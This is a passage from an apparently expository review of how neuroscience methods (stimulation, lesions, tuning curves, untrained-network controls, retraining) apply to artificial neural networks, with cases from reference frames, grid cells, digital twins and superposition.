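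Some of the dependence on eye position could come from the method of stimulation. Suppose a unit with a gain field has an activity of 0.2 when the eyes point left and 0.7 when they point right, and each extra 0.1 moves the network's answer by 1°. Driving the unit to its maximum of 1 adds 0.8 when the eyes point left and 0.3 when they point right, so the evoked saccades are 8° and 3° long. Adding a fixed 0.2 instead evokes a 2° saccade from both positions. An experimenter can test both methods in a network, but it is hard to know which one the current from an electrode resembles.

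Researchers usually sort evoked movements by whether they have a constant direction and length or a constant end point. If stimulation always moves the eyes 10° to the right, eyes that start at 10° left end at 0°, and eyes that start at 10° right end at 20° right. If stimulation always brings the eyes to 10° right, they move 20° from the first starting point and stay still at the second. The second pattern appears in the motor cortex. Graziano, Taylor and colleagues, in *A map of complex movements in motor cortex of primates*, stimulated sites in awake monkeys for half a second to a second. At one site, the mouth opened while the hand formed a grip and moved to the mouth, and the joints ended in this posture whatever posture they started from.

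Eye movements evoked from the superior colliculus suggest that whether a site's evoked movements converge on a goal or stay constant may not show whether the site stores a goal or a vector. According to York University, small gaze shifts evoked from this structure look like fixed vectors and very large ones look goal-directed, but an analysis with the correct 3-D geometry describes both as vectors fixed relative to the eye. The same description fits the lateral intraparietal area. In the frontal eye field and the neighbouring supplementary eye field, the evoked movements range from eye-fixed to head-fixed and body-fixed, so the result in the colliculus is not simply a product of the method.

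Electrical stimulation in a brain is also less precise than changing a unit in a network. The current excites cells around the electrode tip and, through their connections, other cells further away. In a feedforward network, the experimenter can change one unit by an exact amount, and this can affect only later layers.

### Do sharply tuned units matter more?

Stimulation shows what a unit can do to the output. To find out whether the network relies on it, researchers remove it. A natural expectation is that units with clear tuning do the important work, and in 2018 Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They used networks that classify images and measured how selective each unit was for one class:

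$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activity for the class that drives it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activity over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for aeroplanes and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that averages 6 and 4 scores 0.2. The researchers then silenced units and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing highly selective units did about as much harm as removing unselective ones, so a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance.

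The paper also compared networks that had learned real categories with networks that had memorised images with random labels. The memorising networks lost accuracy faster as the experimenters silenced more units. Networks that performed well on new images depended less on any single unit, so it is less surprising that the most interpretable units were dispensable.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how its removal affects overall accuracy, but found that removing one unit could seriously damage accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helped to predict this damage. Overall accuracy hides such effects because each class contributes so little to it. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a lesion that reduces one class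 from 70% correct to zero lowers overall accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. Both papers can be right, since they measure importance for different things. Accuracy on particular classes is the more useful measure for finding out what a unit does.

Removing a unit after training cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. In one network trained on small images, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

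The importance of class-selective units also depends on the stage of training. Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network through training on photographs. Class-selective units appeared in the first few passes through the data and then became much rarer. Removing them early in training harmed the network. Suppressing selectivity during this phase prevented the network from training well, while suppressing it later had little effect. A selective unit in a trained network may be left over from a stage when it was useful.

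These experiments all concern selectivity for the labels the network is trained to output. A unit in an early layer could be sharply tuned to the orientation of a line and still score near zero on the class index, because lines at that orientation appear in images of both aeroplanes and dogs. The results therefore don't show that sharp tuning in general is unimportant.

### Switching off gain, or training without it

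The difference between removing a component and never having it is especially clear for gain modulation. In *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks* (2019), Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues trained small networks to report whether an image showed the object named by a task cue. The objects were handwritten digits, plus new "digits" made by shuffling the pixels of all ten in the same way. With 10, 25 or 50 shuffles, a network had 100, 250 or 500 detection tasks. Half the images contained the cued object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

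The cue selected a gain for each unit and a bias for each unit in the next layer:

$$\mathbf{x}_n=\big[\mathbf{W}_n(\mathbf{g}_{n-1}\circ\mathbf{x}_{n-1})+\mathbf{b}_n\big]_+$$

The bracket with a plus sign denotes ReLU. The weights $\mathbf{W}_n$ were the same for all tasks, while the gains $\mathbf{g}$ and biases $\mathbf{b}$ changed with the cue. The network learned all three jointly during training.

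Thorat and colleagues then switched off one kind of modulation at a time in the trained networks. Removing the gains reduced detection performance by 43.0% on average, to not far above chance, while removing the task-dependent biases reduced it by 3.9%. The lesions alone would suggest that the networks switch tasks almost entirely through gain and that bias contributes little.

They also trained networks with only one kind of modulation, using 32 hidden units and 25 shuffles:

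| Modulation during training | Detection performance |
|---|---|
| Gain and bias | 94.7% |
| Gain alone | 94.8% |
| Bias alone | 90.9% |

A network trained without gain modulation did almost as well. Thorat and colleagues suggest that gain receives larger corrections during training than bias because gain multiplies responses, while bias only adds to them. A network with both may therefore come to rely on gain, even though bias could have achieved most of the same performance. The table comes from one network size and one set of tasks, while the lesion figures are averages over all the trained variants, so the comparison is not matched, but the contrast is still far too large to dismiss.

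Another part of the study used the retraining approach from the start to test whether modulating the early stage of processing helps. It compared networks trained with modulation at both stages with networks trained with modulation only at the late stage. Even with late modulation alone, a network with just 32 hidden units scored 87% on 500 tasks. Early modulation added most when there were few hidden units and many tasks. Only silencing early modulation in networks trained with it would have measured how much those networks had come to depend on it, not whether training with it helps.

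### Redundancy and compensation

Lesions can also miss units that matter. Suppose two units carry the same signal, and an output needs only one of them to work. Removing one unit at a time would make both appear irrelevant, even though removing both destroys the output. If the output instead needs both units, removing either one destroys it, and each unit appears to be solely responsible for the output.

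The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles both cases. It averages the improvement that a unit brings over every order in which one could add the units to an empty network. For two units, with $v$ standing for performance,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

If either unit alone is enough, this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If both are necessary, it gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. Single lesions instead assign each unit 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Because the averaged value is the same in both cases, it doesn't distinguish duplicate units from units that are both necessary, so one should also report the single and joint lesions.

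Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with lesions of several elements at once in a small network that played an arcade game. Single lesions gave biased estimates of what the network's units and connections contributed, and multiple lesions revealed contributions that single lesions had missed. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs to test, so in larger networks researchers have to sample the combinations or silence groups chosen in advance, as Rideaux and colleagues did with congruent and opposite units.

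Compensation is a separate problem, because the rest of the system changes when a part is removed. In animals, this can take days. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats and a song-related area called Nif in songbirds. Learned movements and songs deteriorated severely. After permanent lesions of the same areas, however, these skills recovered without further training. In the birds, silencing Nif disturbed a downstream area that controls song. That area returned to normal within days of a lesion, so temporary silencing had made Nif look more necessary than it was.

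Even with frozen weights, a network can compensate for a silenced unit within a single forward pass. If a layer divides each unit's response by the layer's total, three units with inputs of 6, 3 and 1 give outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Silencing the first raises the other two outputs to 0.75 and 0.25, although their inputs are unchanged. In language models, later layers can also make up for part of what a silenced layer contributed.

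Removal can exaggerate a unit's importance. Suppose a sigmoid unit's activity always stays between 0.70 and 0.75. It conveys very little about the input, but later units have come to rely on a nearly constant 0.7 from it. Setting it to zero removes that constant and may push them out of their working range. Replacing its activity with its average would keep the constant and remove only the variation. Morcos and colleagues, however, found that using the average did more damage than using zero in their image networks. If a result changes with the replacement value, it reflects the method as much as the unit.

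### A check against a known answer

Lindsay proposed checking the methods of neuroscience on artificial networks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had already checked them on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. They simulated it transistor by transistor and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours".

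"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Removal made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped every game in 1,560. The remaining 385 lesions affected some games and spared others. A few transistors appeared essential to *Donkey Kong* alone. But a transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, and a game fails if it uses the missing operation. The usual logic of lesion studies, by which one might call these *Donkey Kong* transistors, would therefore misdescribe what they do.

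Tuning curves did no better. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen and found that some transistors were strongly tuned. These transistors were related to brightness, but only very indirectly, and their tuning did not usefully explain what they did.

The comparison has weak points. A processor is a general-purpose machine that runs games as programs in its memory, so no transistor could be specific to one game, and a search for such transistors was bound to mislead. In a brain or a trained network, learning changes the circuit itself, and parts of it may well specialise. Processors also have little of the redundancy that lets brains survive the loss of single cells, which helps explain why so many lesions stopped all the games.

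The behaviours were also poorly chosen. Whether a game starts is a crude measure, and each game uses a great many operations. An experimenter who compared programs that differed only in whether they added two numbers could have found the adding circuit by removing transistors. The study is therefore more a warning about lesions with badly chosen tasks than proof that lesions cannot work. The warning is serious because the results looked orderly and nothing in the data showed that the tasks were the wrong ones.

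Trained networks avoid several of these objections because they learn their tasks and distribute the computation across many similar units. But their designers usually don't know which algorithm training has produced, so they can't check an analysis against it. A check as strict as the one on the microprocessor needs a network whose algorithm someone has written by hand, like the four units that rotate a reach. In that network, removing $U$ while the head is upright has no effect, because $\sin\theta$ is zero, but the same lesion at a tilt of 30° removes all 5 cm of upward movement.

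## Comparisons with recorded neurons, untrained networks and repeated training

Zipser and Andersen's hidden units resembled neurons in area 7a, which suggested that the network and the brain were solving the same problem. The resemblance could also arise because the modeller showed only the units that matched, because any network with the same inputs has similar units before training, or because of one particular choice of settings. An experimenter can check for these by comparing whole populations, testing the network before training, and retraining it from other random weights and with other settings.

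The easiest mistake to make is showing only selected units. If a kind of tuning appears by chance in 1% of units, a layer of 1,000 units has about ten examples, more than enough to fill a figure.

### Mixed reference frames in cortex

Reference frames are a good test because physiologists have measured them in large samples of neurons. *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates* mapped the visual fields of 280 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and 242 in the frontal eye field (FEF), usually at two fixation points 15° apart. The mean displacement index, which is 0 for an eye-centred field and 1 for a head-centred one, was 0.32 in LIP and 0.35 in FEF. Individual neurons covered the whole scale, with a cluster near the eye-centred end and only a small fraction fully head-centred.

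The same mean shift could arise if every neuron shifted by a third of the eye movement, or if a third of the neurons were head-centred and the rest eye-centred. A network therefore has to match the histogram of shifts, not just the mean.

The true shifts may also be somewhat smaller. The grid of test flashes stayed fixed on the screen, so an eye-centred field could move partly off the grid when the eyes moved. This would pull its measured centre back and make the neuron look partly head-centred. When the analysis used only the parts of each field above 75% of the peak, instead of 50%, the mean index fell to 0.26 in LIP and 0.27 in FEF, which is consistent with such an edge effect.

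Caruso, Pages and colleagues (2021), in *Compensating for a shifting world*, found many more mixed neurons. They recorded from six monkeys, two for each of three regions: LIP together with the neighbouring medial intraparietal area, FEF, and the superior colliculus. The monkeys looked towards lights and sounds from three starting positions. For each neuron, Caruso and colleagues calculated how well the tuning curves from the three eye positions lined up, first with targets plotted relative to the eyes and then relative to the head. With only two eye positions, the scores would be

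$$\rho_{\text{eye}}=\mathrm{corr}_x\big[R(x,e_1),\,R(x,e_2)\big],\qquad \rho_{\text{head}}=\mathrm{corr}_h\big[R(h-e_1,e_1),\,R(h-e_2,e_2)\big]$$

where $h$ is head-centred position. They classed a neuron as eye-centred or head-centred if that score was significantly higher than the other, and as hybrid if the two did not differ.

*Distinct spatial coordinate of visual and vestibular heading signals* similarly classified heading-tuned neurons by whether an eye-centred or a head-centred model fitted them better. It covered MSTd and FEFsem, a part of the frontal eye field involved in smooth eye movements. The table combines the two sets of results.

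| Area and signal | Eye-centred | Head-centred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTd, visual heading | 75.5% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| MSTd, vestibular heading | 24.1% | 61.1% | 14.8% |
| FEFsem, visual heading | 36.3% | 7.0% | 56.7% |
| FEFsem, vestibular heading | 23.9% | 42.3% | 33.8% |
| FEF, sound, at onset | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| FEF, sound, during the eye movement | 30% | 9% | 61% |

About 60% of the visual responses in FEF were eye-centred throughout. In the parietal areas, most responses were hybrid for both vision and hearing. The largest class there was neurons whose tuning curves changed shape as well as position, so they lined up in neither frame. In the superior colliculus, over 60% of the responses to sound were eye-centred by the time of the eye movement. Head-centred responses stayed below 20% in all three regions.

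The last column of the table partly reflects noise. A neuron with weak or variable responses gets low scores in both frames, which tends to put it among the hybrids, as Caruso and colleagues acknowledge. A noiseless network, measured perfectly, would have fewer hybrids even if it worked exactly like the cortex. For a fair comparison, the experimenter has to give the network's units the same coarse grid of targets, number of noisy trials and exclusion rules as the neurons.

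Gain fields may inflate the hybrid share too. *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields* points out that Caruso and colleagues subtracted a single average from the responses at all eye positions, which can distort the correlation when gain differs. Suppose a purely eye-centred neuron responds 2, 4 and 2 to three retinal positions at one eye position and 6, 12 and 6 at another. Subtracting each curve's own mean gives a $\rho_{\text{eye}}$ of 1, whereas subtracting the common mean of 5.3 gives −0.40. A threefold change in gain is not unusual, since Andersen and Mountcastle's median ratio over 20° of gaze was 3.8.

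The tasks also differed. The monkeys in Caruso and colleagues' experiment had to look at the targets, and sounds were mixed in with lights, whereas the flashes in the other study were irrelevant to the monkeys' task. Attention may shift visual fields towards a head-centred frame. Differences in attention could also explain a disagreement about area VIP, where some recordings found visual fields ranging from eye-centred to head-centred, while Sunkara and colleagues describe the heading signals as close to eye-centred. The proportions are therefore not fixed properties of an area, and a network that matches one experiment could fail to match another.

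Among the trained networks, Zipser and Andersen's can match only the eye-centred end of the scale, because the peaks of its hidden units' tuning curves cannot shift. Xing and Andersen's networks, the hand-position network trained by density estimation, and Deneve and colleagues' feedback network all have intermediate units, but producing such units is much easier than predicting how many neurons fall at each point on the scale.

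The feedback model did lead to one such prediction. According to *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields*, its proponents expected visual fields in LIP, FEF and the superior colliculus to be largely eye-centred, given the sensory properties of those areas. The fields of the 522 neurons in LIP and FEF are consistent with this. The same paper suggests that feedback from head-centred neurons in VIP might cause the small shifts that remain, but notes that it is unclear why VIP, if it already has a head-centred map, would send back signals that make LIP only slightly head-centred.

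### A gain field from random weights

Matching a population is still not evidence of a shared problem if the network matched it before training. For gain fields, a small calculation shows how serious this worry is. Take a hidden unit with random weights, a threshold of zero, and inputs from the retina and from an eye-position signal. Suppose the retinal weights happen to supply −1, 2, 5, 1 and −2 for lights at five positions, and the eye-position weight adds −2, 0 or 2. The unit's outputs are:

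| Eye position | −40° on retina | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 20° | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The preferred retinal position is 0° in every row, the peak rises linearly from 3 to 7, and the separability index $S$ is 97%. An experimenter would record a planar gain field from this unit even though it is untrained.

This is an inference from how such units work, not an experimental result. It holds for almost any unit that adds the two signals and passes the sum through a rising function. The exceptions are units that stay silent or saturated and units with almost no weight on eye position. Gain fields in the first hidden layer are therefore not evidence that training shaped the units.

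Relations between a unit's weights are better evidence, because random weights are independent of each other. Andersen and colleagues predicted one such relation, that a unit's gain fields for eye and head position slope in the same direction. In an untrained network, the two directions would be independent and would lie within 45° of each other only a quarter of the time. A modeller could also compare the correlation between units' retinal preferences and eye-position slopes before and after training.

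### Place-like units in networks that never navigated

Comparisons with untrained networks have raised more doubts about research on navigation, where neurons are often named after their tuning. Besides place cells, these include head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way, and border cells, which fire near walls. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for all three types in networks built to recognise objects in photographs.

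They made a virtual laboratory room and recorded the view from 289 locations in 24 directions each, 6,936 views in all. They fed the views to several networks, including the convolutional network VGG-16 and a vision transformer, which works without convolutions. Each network came in two versions, one trained on object recognition and one with random weights. Luo and colleagues then did three things:

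1. They fitted linear readouts for location, heading and distance to the nearest wall, and tested them on locations the readouts had not seen.
2. They applied criteria from neuroscience to decide which units counted as place, head-direction or border cells.
3. They removed the units that scored highest on these criteria, refitted the readouts and measured the error again.

Readouts from every network, including those with random weights, did far better than chance. Many units met the criteria for one or more cell types, and most tuned units combined several properties. Removing the best-scoring units affected the readouts only slightly, about as much as removing the same number at random. Luo and colleagues conclude that such cells arise in any sufficiently complex system and that spatial cognition does not depend on them.

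Random networks have place-like units because the view changes smoothly as an observer moves. Any smooth function of the view therefore also changes smoothly with location, and in a small room it will often have a single peak.

The removal result is weak evidence about which units a navigating system would use. If many units carry independent, equally noisy information about location, the readout error is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of units, so removing any tenth of them raises the error by only about 5%. The readout was also refitted after each removal, so the test shows only that the remaining units contain the information.

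Three reviews appeared with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. One reviewer found the support for its claims about cell types convincing, while the other two judged that the larger conclusion went well beyond the results. Between them, the three raised these objections:

- The tuning was weaker than in the brain. Most tuned units also depended on heading, and few were place cells that ignored it, unlike in the hippocampus. Some "border cells" seemed to respond to the view of a wall from one angle.
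- The walls of the virtual room had distinctive features, so simple visual filters might have identified each location.
- Rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, where a unit driven only by images would have nothing to respond to.
- When a landmark moves, the brain's head-direction cells rotate together and keep their relative preferences. Independent visual detectors would not do this.
- The study did not look at grid cells, which are harder to explain as responses to a view.

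One reviewer added that Luo and colleagues needed to show both that a control exists and that the recordings are no better than it, but they had not compared the two quantitatively.

They replied that the networks were null models, not models of the brain. The networks were meant to show what the usual criteria pick up without any spatial system, and they planned to repeat the tests with blurred images and other rooms. The narrower claim about the criteria is sound. If 20% of the units in a trained network pass a place-cell test, this means little without the percentage for the same network before training. But the study gives no reason to think that hippocampal place cells are superfluous. Experiments that manipulate those cells directly, which one reviewer cited, are much better evidence about that.

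### Number-tuned units before training

Some neurons in monkeys with no training in number respond most to a particular number of items. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, tested whether such tuning could exist without learning. They shuffled the filter weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, and then showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Because more dots usually also mean more dark area, they used three different sets of patterns to guard against units that only seemed tuned to number. Some units in the shuffled network were still tuned to number.

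A unit can respond most strongly to an intermediate number even if no earlier unit does. Suppose one input rises with the number of dots $n$ as $n/(n+5)$, and another falls as $1-n/20$ until it reaches zero. A unit adds the two and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. Its output is 0.12 for one dot, 0.25 for five, 0.17 for ten and zero for twenty, with the peak at five. Random weights will produce many such sums of rising and falling inputs.

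Shuffling rearranges the weights but keeps their values, so the network still has the spread of weights that training produced. A network with fresh random weights is therefore a stricter control. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports preliminary evidence that even an untrained network has units tuned to zero items, though with a "seemingly immature" representation of number. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that multilayer networks with only simple spatial filters are already remarkably good at telling numbers of items apart, and argues that such built-in constraints work together with general learning.

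Newborn animals of several species can estimate number, and tuning in untrained networks might explain how they do so without training. These results therefore strengthen the case that number sense needs no special learning, whereas the same kind of control in Luo and colleagues' study weakens the case for a special spatial system. Both arguments still require evidence that the brain's tuning resembles the untrained network's more than the trained one's.

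Testing whether early tuning matters later requires following the units through training. A control before training is not enough, because a unit can keep the same tuning curve while its outgoing weights change completely. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* followed the units in a network that was already trained on objects and then learned to match groups of items to number symbols. It examined how the existing number units changed and which features of single units and of the population predicted the network's accuracy.

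### The dispute over grid cells

A grid cell fires in a triangular lattice, which is more distinctive than a place cell's tuning, so a hidden unit should be less likely to match it by accident. Many researchers link grid cells to path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) trained recurrent networks on navigation tasks and compared their units with recorded grid cells, border cells, cells tuned to running speed and cells with irregular spatial firing. Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in another network the same year. These results seemed to confirm the link between grid cells and path integration, and could be read as showing that any system that has to integrate its path will develop grid cells.

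In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks on path integration with different designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but few had grid-like units, and whether these units appeared depended on particular choices about the output the network had to produce. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had earlier developed a theory of these networks, replied that the theory correctly predicts when grid-like units will and won't appear.

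The crux is the training target. Such networks often learn to report position through a set of artificial place cells, and the modeller chooses their shape. Suppose each has a central peak of width $\sigma_1$ with a wider dip of width $\sigma_2$ subtracted from it, and the two have equal total size. The strength of spatial frequency $k$ in this target is

$$\hat p(k)=e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}$$

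which is zero at $k=0$, rises to a maximum and falls again. The maximum is at

$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}}$$

A hidden layer with limited capacity reproduces the targets best if it represents the strongest frequencies. Three waves of the strongest frequency, $k^*$, at 60° to one another make a triangular lattice whose points are $4\pi/(\sqrt3\,k^*)$ apart. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the spacing is about 91 cm. Halving both widths halves the spacing. If the target is a plain bell without the dip, the strongest frequency is zero, so no particular spacing is favored.

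The waves could also combine into stripes or squares. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* attributes the triangular pattern to non-negative responses and limited energy, combined with the structure of the task. The uniqueness theorem described earlier explains how these two limits can determine the tuning of single units.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about their simulations. The defenders have a theory that predicts when grids should appear, which is much better than an unexplained resemblance. But if the shape of the target determines the preferred frequency, grid-like units do not follow from path integration alone, and a match between the network's grid spacing and an animal's may only reflect the widths the modeller chose.

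Other tasks can also produce grids. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in three kinds of network. Two learned to navigate from images, and one of these had no memory, so it could not add up movements over time. The third, which had four layers of 256 units, only classified images. The navigation networks again had artificial place cells as outputs, 256 in this case, and this target could have contributed to their grids but not to those in the image classifier. Such results raise the question in the subtitle of Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*: "If grid cells are the answer, is path integration the question?"

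A more recent model is trained without place-cell targets. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) notes that recurrent networks trained on path integration tend to develop grid-like units, while those trained to reproduce their sensory input tend to develop place-like ones. The new model has no information about its location and learns only to predict the next sensory observation. It develops both types of unit, although place cells dominate under some settings.

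The model also matches several experiments qualitatively, which is a better test than the lattice alone. The firing patterns of real grid cells merge when an experimenter removes a wall between rooms and break up in a maze of narrow parallel corridors, and the model's units respond similarly. In the model, place cells also appear before grid cells, as they do in young animals. If the model is right, grid cells might come from predicting what comes next, with path integration as one use of them. Because the model's results depend on its settings, it still needs the kind of sweep that Schaeffer and colleagues ran.

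### Differences between training runs

The grid-cell dispute was mainly about the effects of changing the settings. A weaker form of retraining changes only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Modellers often report that a result held for several seeds, but a pattern that comes from the training target will appear in every run if the target stays the same.

A few training runs with different seeds give only a rough estimate of how often a type of unit appears. A type that appears in 55% of runs would still appear in all five of five runs about 5% of the time, so five successes cannot rule out that nearly half of all runs would not produce it.

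Some properties vary strongly with the seed. In Zipser's copying network, the units' preferred axes rotated from one run to the next. In the recurrent networks that Wierda and colleagues trained in 2025, the number of choice-selective units varied with accuracy, so a modeller who examined only one, picked at random, could have reached very different conclusions about how common such units are.

The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one run does not correspond to unit 17 in another. One can instead compare the runs' histograms of preferred inputs, displacement indices and separability scores. Each run should count as one observation, because even a thousand units from one network are a single sample of what training can produce. If the histograms differ but the networks' outputs agree, the task does not require that particular tuning.

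*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* trained each of its eight digital-twin designs with three seeds, which allows a rough comparison of how much results vary between seeds and between designs. A linear readout of the frozen features classified gratings by orientation, with eight possible orientations and chance at 12.5%. Accuracy was 77.6% for the original convolutional design (standard deviation 2.2 points), 61.4% for SqueezeNet, a compact image network (9.1 points), and 41.1% for ShuffleNet (5.2 points).

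The differences between designs were larger than those between seeds in this test, but the seed mattered much more for SqueezeNet than for the original design. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

### Models fitted to the mouse visual cortex

The networks discussed so far were trained on tasks, and a match with neurons was expected to emerge from that training. Models such as these digital twins learn directly from recordings, so their outputs resemble neurons because they are trained to. Whether the resemblance extends beyond the outputs can only be tested in their hidden units.

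*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* compared eight model designs and found that visual information tended to be easier to read out from the models that predicted neural activity better. The correlation between prediction accuracy and readout performance was 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not significant with so few designs. The hidden units' average orientation selectivity and their preferred spatial frequency, about 0.08 cycles per degree, were broadly compatible with values for the mouse.

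Models that predicted the neurons almost equally well could still have different hidden features. The original design and SqueezeNet predicted them with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533 and detected contrast equally well, but they differed by 16 points in the orientation test. A researcher using either model as a substitute for the mouse could not have told from the prediction scores which one represented orientation as the animal does.

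Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined a much larger model as a physiologist might. The model was trained on neural recordings from several mice watching natural videos. It passes each video through an encoder of ten convolutional layers, then a recurrent module, and finally a readout fitted separately to each mouse. Bertram and colleagues showed it 88 sequences of drifting gratings and flowing patterns and recorded how sampled units at every stage responded over time.

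They then made a map in which each point was a unit, and units with similar responses to the same stimuli lay close together. In the mouse retina, neurons form separate clusters on such a map, one for each known cell type. In the primary visual cortex, they form a continuum. Because the map includes all the sampled units, it avoids the problem of chosen examples. It also revealed several differences from the mouse:

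- In the encoder, one group of units stayed strongly active throughout every stimulus and had no preference for direction or pattern. The retina has no such neurons. In the cortex, only some inhibitory neurons have low selectivity, and they blend into the rest of the population.
- The recurrent module was the most lifelike stage. Its units preferred particular directions or orientations, and stimuli were easiest to tell apart from its activity.
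- The readout units fell into tight clusters. All the units of one feature map (the copies of one filter at different positions) responded in nearly the same way, with less variety than even a single cell type in the retina.
- The final outputs formed a continuum like the cortex, but too many of them responded only briefly.

The model can produce lifelike outputs from unlifelike units because it predicts each neuron as a weighted sum of readout features, $\hat r_n=\sum_k a_{nk}\,\phi_k$. With enough features $\phi_k$, the weights $a_{nk}$ can approximate many different neurons even if no neuron resembles any of the features. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, a change to the weights can also cancel out a change to the features. Prediction accuracy alone therefore only loosely constrains the tuning of the hidden units.

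Bertram and colleagues suggest adding recurrent connections to the early layers and restricting the features available to the readout. If the restricted model predicted the recordings as well as the unrestricted one, the extra features would only have made fitting easier, whereas worse predictions would mean that the specialised features had been compensating for something the earlier stages lack.

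## Tuning curves in large vision and language models

Tuning-curve analysis only needs a property to vary and a second signal to vary with it, so it can also be applied to networks trained on photographs or text, which usually have no eye position. The property can be the angle of a curve in an image classifier, or a count or concept in a language model. The second signal can be the surrounding text or the input's modality (picture, sound or words).

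### From curves to concepts, 2018 to 2023

In early work from 2018, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair showed AlexNet simple silhouettes like those physiologists had used to study V4, an area of monkey cortex that responds to shape. Many of the network's units preferred a particular curvature at a particular place on an outline, and some came close to the best V4 neurons. The V4-like units kept much the same preference when the shape moved within the image, although nobody had given the network any information about outlines in training.

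In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of curve detectors in another image classifier, InceptionV1. They drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Each unit responded most strongly at one orientation and less as the curve turned away from it, and the units' preferred orientations together covered the full circle.

In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported units in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that responded to a concept in several forms. One responded to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". All three inputs were images, so the unit generalised across styles of image, not across separate input channels.

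Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) came closer to a true change of modality by feeding images into a transformer trained only on text. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, which contain the hidden units discussed here, process each token separately. Schwettmann and colleagues found units in these layers that turned visual information into related words, and changing the units' activity changed the model's captions.

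### What replaces posture

Unlike most of these second signals, a change in posture has a size, such as 20° to the right, and posture combines with retinal position by a known sum. A change from photograph to word has no size, so the displacement index is undefined for it.

| Property varied | Second signal | What a shift would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of a curve | Position or radius | A new preferred angle, in degrees |
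| Position in a line of text | Width of the line | A new preferred position, in characters |
| Number | Digit or spelled-out word | A new preferred number, but no displacement index |
| Concept | Picture, sound or text | A different preferred concept |
| Colour or shape of an object | Text prompt | A different preferred colour or shape |

Concepts also have no natural order. One can plot a unit's responses to "dog", "cat" and "cow" in any order, so no peak can move partway from one concept to the next. Gain and separability still apply, because they only require a matrix of responses. If a unit's responses are 2, 6 and 4 to three spoken words and 1, 3 and 2 to the same words in writing, its gain for written words is half its gain for spoken words.

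### More features than units

Large networks have another complication, which Elhage and colleagues analysed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several of them. Suppose four units store six features, each of which is either present or absent:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
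|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The digit 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quotation mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

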